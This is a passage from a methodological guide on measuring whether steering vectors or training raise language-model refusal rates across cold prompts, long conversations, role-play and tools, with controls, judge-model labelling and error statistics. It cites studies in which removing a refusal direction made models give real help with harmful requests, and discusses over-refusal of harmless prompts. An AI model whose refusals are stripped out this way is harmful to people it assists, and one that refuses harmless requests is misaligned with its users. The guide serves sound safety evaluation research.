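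The requests must also leave room for the refusal rate to rise. If the unmodified model already refuses 97% of them, an intervention can add at most 3 points. But selecting requests by how the model answered them makes those answers an unreliable baseline, because an unusual run of answers tends not to repeat. For the benchmark prompts in Jordan's study, compliance was 42.3% during selection and 23.1% when Jordan sent the same prompts again, although a stricter counting rule may explain part of the drop. A researcher who used the selection figure as a baseline would have credited the intervention with a 19-point fall in compliance that happened without it. The baseline and the figure for the source prompt therefore both have to come from new runs.

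### Building the contexts

The final request should be worded the same way in every context, with only the material around it changing, so that a difference in refusals can't come from a different question. The cold version, where the model sees the request with no history, matters most because it shows how the model responds without any context, and because Jordan's results depended heavily on using it as the baseline.

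To find out whether an effect fades, researchers need to test more than one conversation length, such as two, four and eight harmless turns. When they test how an earlier refusal affects the model, the refused request should be about a different topic, because asking for a smaller version of a refused request has an effect of its own. If the model has tools, they need to score both its tool calls and its final message, because it can say it refuses and still carry out the request.

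The number of answers needed for such a design grows quickly. Testing sixty requests in six contexts on two versions of the model, with five repeats, produces 3,600 answers before any controls are added.

### Controls

A steering vector might change refusals only because it pushes the activations hard. To check this, researchers add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) made a similar comparison by removing either a refusal direction or a random one. In one of its models, human raters found real help with the harmful request in 17 of 28 answers (60.7%) with the refusal direction removed, against 1 of 17 (5.9%) with the random direction removed. The samples were small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

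One random vector isn't enough as a control. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* tried three, and at a moderate strength none had much effect, but at a very high strength one partly broke the model's refusals. It also used a stricter control, a direction computed in the usual way after shuffling the labels on the examples. For an intervention that trains the model, the nearest equivalent is training for the same number of steps on an unrelated example.

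A random vector usually has little effect, so beating one is a fairly weak test. Passing it shows that the direction matters, but not that the direction is about refusal.

A test of generalisation should include harmless requests. If refusals of these rise as much as refusals of harmful ones, the intervention has made the model refuse indiscriminately. The choice of harmless requests affects how sensitive this check is. Jordan found that six recent models refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but 15.2 to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. An intervention that makes a model moderately more cautious might show up only on the harder set. The test should also present the harmless requests in every context used for the harmful ones, because a persona or a set of tools can cause over-refusal that doesn't appear when a request is sent on its own.

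Finding no significant rise in over-refusal does not show that there was none. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which steered models that answer questions about images, makes this point about its own checks. To claim that an intervention does not seriously increase over-refusal, researchers can set a limit in advance, say 5 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the increase to lie below it. An interval from −4 to +12 points would fail this test because it is compatible with both no rise and a serious one.

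The last control checks that the text is coherent. *Angular Steering* (2025) used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Garbled text usually scores badly, but a model stuck in a loop can score well because repeated words are easy to predict. A person or a judge model should therefore also read some of the answers. The raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* labelled refusal, real assistance and coherence separately, so that nonsense wouldn't be counted as refusal or assistance.

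### Fixed messages, simulated users and replayed histories

Researchers can write the user's messages in advance, have another model play the user and react to each answer, or replay an existing conversation and collect only a new answer. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 200 matched cases. The benchmark tests whether a model keeps track of a user's changing needs, not whether it refuses, but researchers testing refusals have to choose among the same methods.

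| How the conversation was produced | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Fixed user messages | 43.5% |
| Simulated user who reacts to the answers | 36.5% |
| Replayed user messages from an earlier run | 35.0% |
| Whole conversation supplied, only the last answer new | 32.5% |

With 200 cases, each figure has a margin of error of almost 7 points, so only the result for fixed messages clearly differs from the others. The researchers think fixed messages made the task easier by stating every fact plainly.

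A borrowed history can matter more than the averages show. Chen, Li and colleagues took cases that one model had passed and another had failed, then gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. It then passed 45.8% of the time, or 62.5% when it was given the whole conversation, including the other model's answers. Borrowing from a failed conversation turned passes into failures about as often. When a model reused its own earlier conversation, at most 3.6% of the verdicts changed. Because the cases were chosen from those where the two models disagreed, these figures show how strong the effect can be, not how often it occurs.

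Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, found a smaller effect in role-play. They rewrote the character's side of five real conversations in better or worse prose without changing the plot. Compared with the originals, the better-written versions raised the next answer's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse-written versions lowered it by 0.13.

A borrowed history can therefore be unfair to one of the models when researchers compare two, but using an identical history helps when they compare one model with and without an intervention, because it can't explain any difference between the two versions. The result holds only for histories like the ones in the test, so researchers should use several, including some in which the earlier answers are the model's own.

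An identical history leaves out how an intervention that is active from the first turn changes the earlier answers. These may affect later answers, as when Yang and colleagues' model kept complying because of reasoning it had written under steering. Fixing only the user messages and letting each version of the model write its own answers captures this effect. Running both designs separates the intervention's direct effect on the last answer from its effect through the earlier conversation. However, fixed messages can stop making sense. If the model refuses and the next message thanks it for the instructions, the test no longer measures the same thing.

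A simulated user avoids that and comes closest to showing what a persistent person could get out of a model. But the two versions of the model then face different messages, so a difference in refusals may partly come from the user. Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), an assistant did worse with a model trained to write like a user than with GPT-4o playing the user. Many simulated users also aren't very lifelike. Zhu and colleagues asked a judge model to pick the real person's message from a pair. The judge wrongly picked the simulated message 18% of the time when the model that wrote it was merely told to play the user, and 56% of the time when that model was trained on the person's own messages, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

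A test can compromise between a script and a free simulation. Zheng and colleagues used a fixed plan and had a model word each message to suit the conversation. Most of the people who checked 425 of these messages rated 82.1% of them natural. In *TurnFlow*, written rules determine what the user does next and a model only phrases it. When Chen, Li and colleagues let a model play the user freely, it often ended the conversation early or never reached the final test.

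A sensible order is to start with identical histories, continue with fixed messages, and then use a simulated user to look for failures that the more controlled tests missed.

### Labelling the answers

A judge model needs the earlier conversation when the last request depends on it. In Jamil and Schmitt's conversations, a question about what doctors usually prescribe looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know the user's plan. Jordan's final requests made sense on their own, so the judges didn't need the history.

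Showing the judge less hides which condition the answer came from and stops the history from influencing the judgement. Zhu and colleagues measured this influence by swapping the history shown to the judge while keeping the answers the same. The answers scored 0.16 points lower on average after the better-written history, probably because they looked worse by comparison. Similarly, a judge that has just read a lurid role-play might rate a moderately harmful answer as mild. If the judge must see the history, researchers can relabel a sample without it and count how many labels change.

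Hiding the condition may not fully work. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed all the instructions that distinguished three versions of a chatbot, but a simple classifier still identified the version from its answers 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They had only 27 conversations, so the exact figure is uncertain. Steered models may well have recognisable habits too.

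That matters because of how a judge's errors affect the result. Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, $a$ the share of refusals that the judge recognises, and $b$ the share of other answers it wrongly calls refusals. The measured rate is

$$m=a\,p+b\,(1-p)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same with and without the intervention, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $a-b$. With $a=0.95$ and $b=0.05$, a true gain of 20 points is measured as 18, which is a tolerable error. But suppose the intervention only makes the model's answers more apologetic, and this raises $b$ to 0.15. The measured refusal rate then rises from 68% to 71%, even though the true rate stays at 70%.

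To check the judge, two people should independently label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's labels, then settle their disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) did this with 100 answers, and its judge correctly identified whether the model had complied in 95 of them. The sample should include every context, both versions of the model and plenty of difficult cases.

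Simple agreement can mislead when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, two judges agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers about whether the answer was unsafe. Since each called only about 8% of the answers unsafe, they would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.68 (the paper reports 0.67), which is decent but much less impressive than 95%.

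Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a more extreme case. When they translated answers giving advice on subjects such as finance, one judge gave the same refusal label across languages 99.9% of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement was zero because there were hardly any refusals. Corrected scores become unstable when one label is this rare, so it's best to report both figures and include enough examples of each label. The study's six judges were also more consistent about violence than about advice, which is a reason to check a judge separately for each category of harm.

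A second judge helps most if it comes from a different developer, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) paired a Llama judge with a Qwen judge for this reason, and found that they agreed more often on two labels than on three. Disagreement also shows where the labels can't support a conclusion. Jordan's two judges disagreed on 20 to 29% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, depending on the condition, which left even the direction of the effect uncertain for that model. Disagreement made little difference to the results for the other models. A human check is still needed because two judges can agree on a wrong label. In Jordan's check, a person agreed with the judges on 91.0% of the answers that both had labelled the same way, and most of the errors were answers the judges had wrongly called refusals or partial refusals.

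### More requests or more repeats?

Chance affects a measured gain in two ways. The intervention works better on some requests than on others, and the model may answer the same request differently each time. With $n$ requests and $K$ repeats of each, the variance of the average gain is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true gain between requests and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeats of one request. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more requests reduce both.

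In Jordan's results for Opus 5, sending 60 requests once each gave a margin of error of 12.9 points. Sending 10 requests ten times each gave a wider margin of 19.4 points, even though it took 100 conversations instead of 60. Sending 60 requests ten times each gave a margin of about 8.6 points.

By contrast, Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on tests with correct answers, such as maths and coding, the variation between repeats was usually larger than the variation between questions when comparing two models question by question. On a coding test with 164 problems, pairing the results and averaging over repeats cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Similar models tend to fail the same problems, so the difference between them changes little from one problem to the next. In Jordan's experiment, however, the effects varied widely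 between requests. An intervention on refusals could follow either pattern, so researchers can run a small pilot with a few repeats to measure both variances before deciding how to spend the rest of their budget.

Asking the same question repeatedly brings diminishing returns. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because that changes the behaviour under study.

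The worst mistake is to treat every answer as independent. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

$$1+\rho\,(K-1)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same request. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and each of 60 requests has ten answers, the design effect is 5.5, so the 600 answers carry about as much information as 109 independent ones. Miller found that, in tests with groups of related questions, the correct standard error could be three times the naive one.

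Resampling by request, a form of the bootstrap, avoids the problem. The researcher draws 60 times at random from the 60 test requests, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each request drawn. The researcher then computes the average gain, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. Rewordings of one request should stay together in each draw, since they aren't independent either. Jamil and Schmitt resampled whole scenarios in this way, keeping every turn and every model's answers, and 26 of their 28 pairs of models kept the same order by collapse rate in at least 95% of the draws.

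This interval applies to new requests similar to those in the test. Six categories of harm are too few to infer much about a seventh, and *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that a related method of calculating errors needs about 50 independent groups.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers have a steering vector that raises the refusal rate on its source prompt from 40% to 95%, measured over 100 new attempts with each version of the model. They then test 60 held-out harmful requests, ten from each of six categories, with five repeats per cell. They also test 60 harmless requests that look harmful.

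| Cell | Without the vector | With the vector | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt, cold | 40% | 95% | +55 | +44 to +66 |
| Held-out, cold | 70% | 90% | +20 | +12 to +28 |
| Held-out, after eight harmless turns | 66% | 75% | +9 | +2 to +16 |
| Held-out, after an unrelated refusal | 88% | 93% | +5 | +1 to +9 |
| Held-out, in role-play | 25% | 27% | +2 | −4 to +8 |
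| Held-out, with tools | 35% | 38% | +3 | −3 to +9 |
| Harmless requests, cold | 4% | 5% | +1 | −2 to +4 |
| Held-out, cold, random vector | 70% | 71% | +1 | −5 to +7 |

The intervals for the sets of 60 requests come from the gain on each request. On the cold held-out requests, for instance, the gains have a standard deviation of 30 points, so the margin is

$$1.96\times\frac{30}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 7.6$$

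Resampling by request would give nearly the same result. The interval for the source prompt, however, covers only the chance variation from repeating that one prompt, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about other prompts.

The refusal rates with the vector would mislead on their own, so they should be compared with the rates without it. With the vector, the model refused 93% of requests after an unrelated refusal and 90% in the cold cell. But after an unrelated refusal it already refused 88% without the vector, so the vector added only 5 of the 12 percentage points available (42%), compared with 20 of 30 (67%) in the cold cell. In role-play the vector added only 2 of the 75 points available, so a lack of room can't explain the small increase there.

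The intervals for the cold requests and the eight-turn conversations overlap, but each request appears in both cells, so the researchers can subtract its gain after eight turns from its cold gain. The average difference is 11 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval for that average runs from about 3 to 19 points, which excludes zero, so the gain is smaller after eight turns. Cells with two and four turns would show whether the gain shrinks gradually or drops as soon as there is any earlier conversation.

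The researchers can conclude that the vector raises refusals well beyond its source prompt and that part of this effect disappears after eight harmless turns. They have no good evidence that it works in role-play or with tools, although they can't rule out gains of 8 or 9 points. Over-refusal on cold requests stayed below the 5-point limit suggested earlier, and the random vector had no noticeable effect.

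Other results in the same cells would allow other conclusions. The next table gives four possible sets of gains, in points, each with a margin of about 7 points. The answers are coherent in every case.

| Source prompt | Held-out, cold | After eight turns | Role-play and tools | Harmless requests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +55 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | Specific to the source prompt |
| +55 | +20 | +4 | +18 | +1 | General but fading |
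| +55 | +20 | +19 | +2 | +1 | Bound to ordinary chat |
| +55 | +20 | +19 | +18 | +24 | Indiscriminate |

In the first case, rewordings of the source prompt would show whether the vector depends on the exact wording or on the topic. In the third, role-play and tools should be tested separately, because a vector could work in one and not the other. The fourth would look like the best result if the test included only harmful requests.
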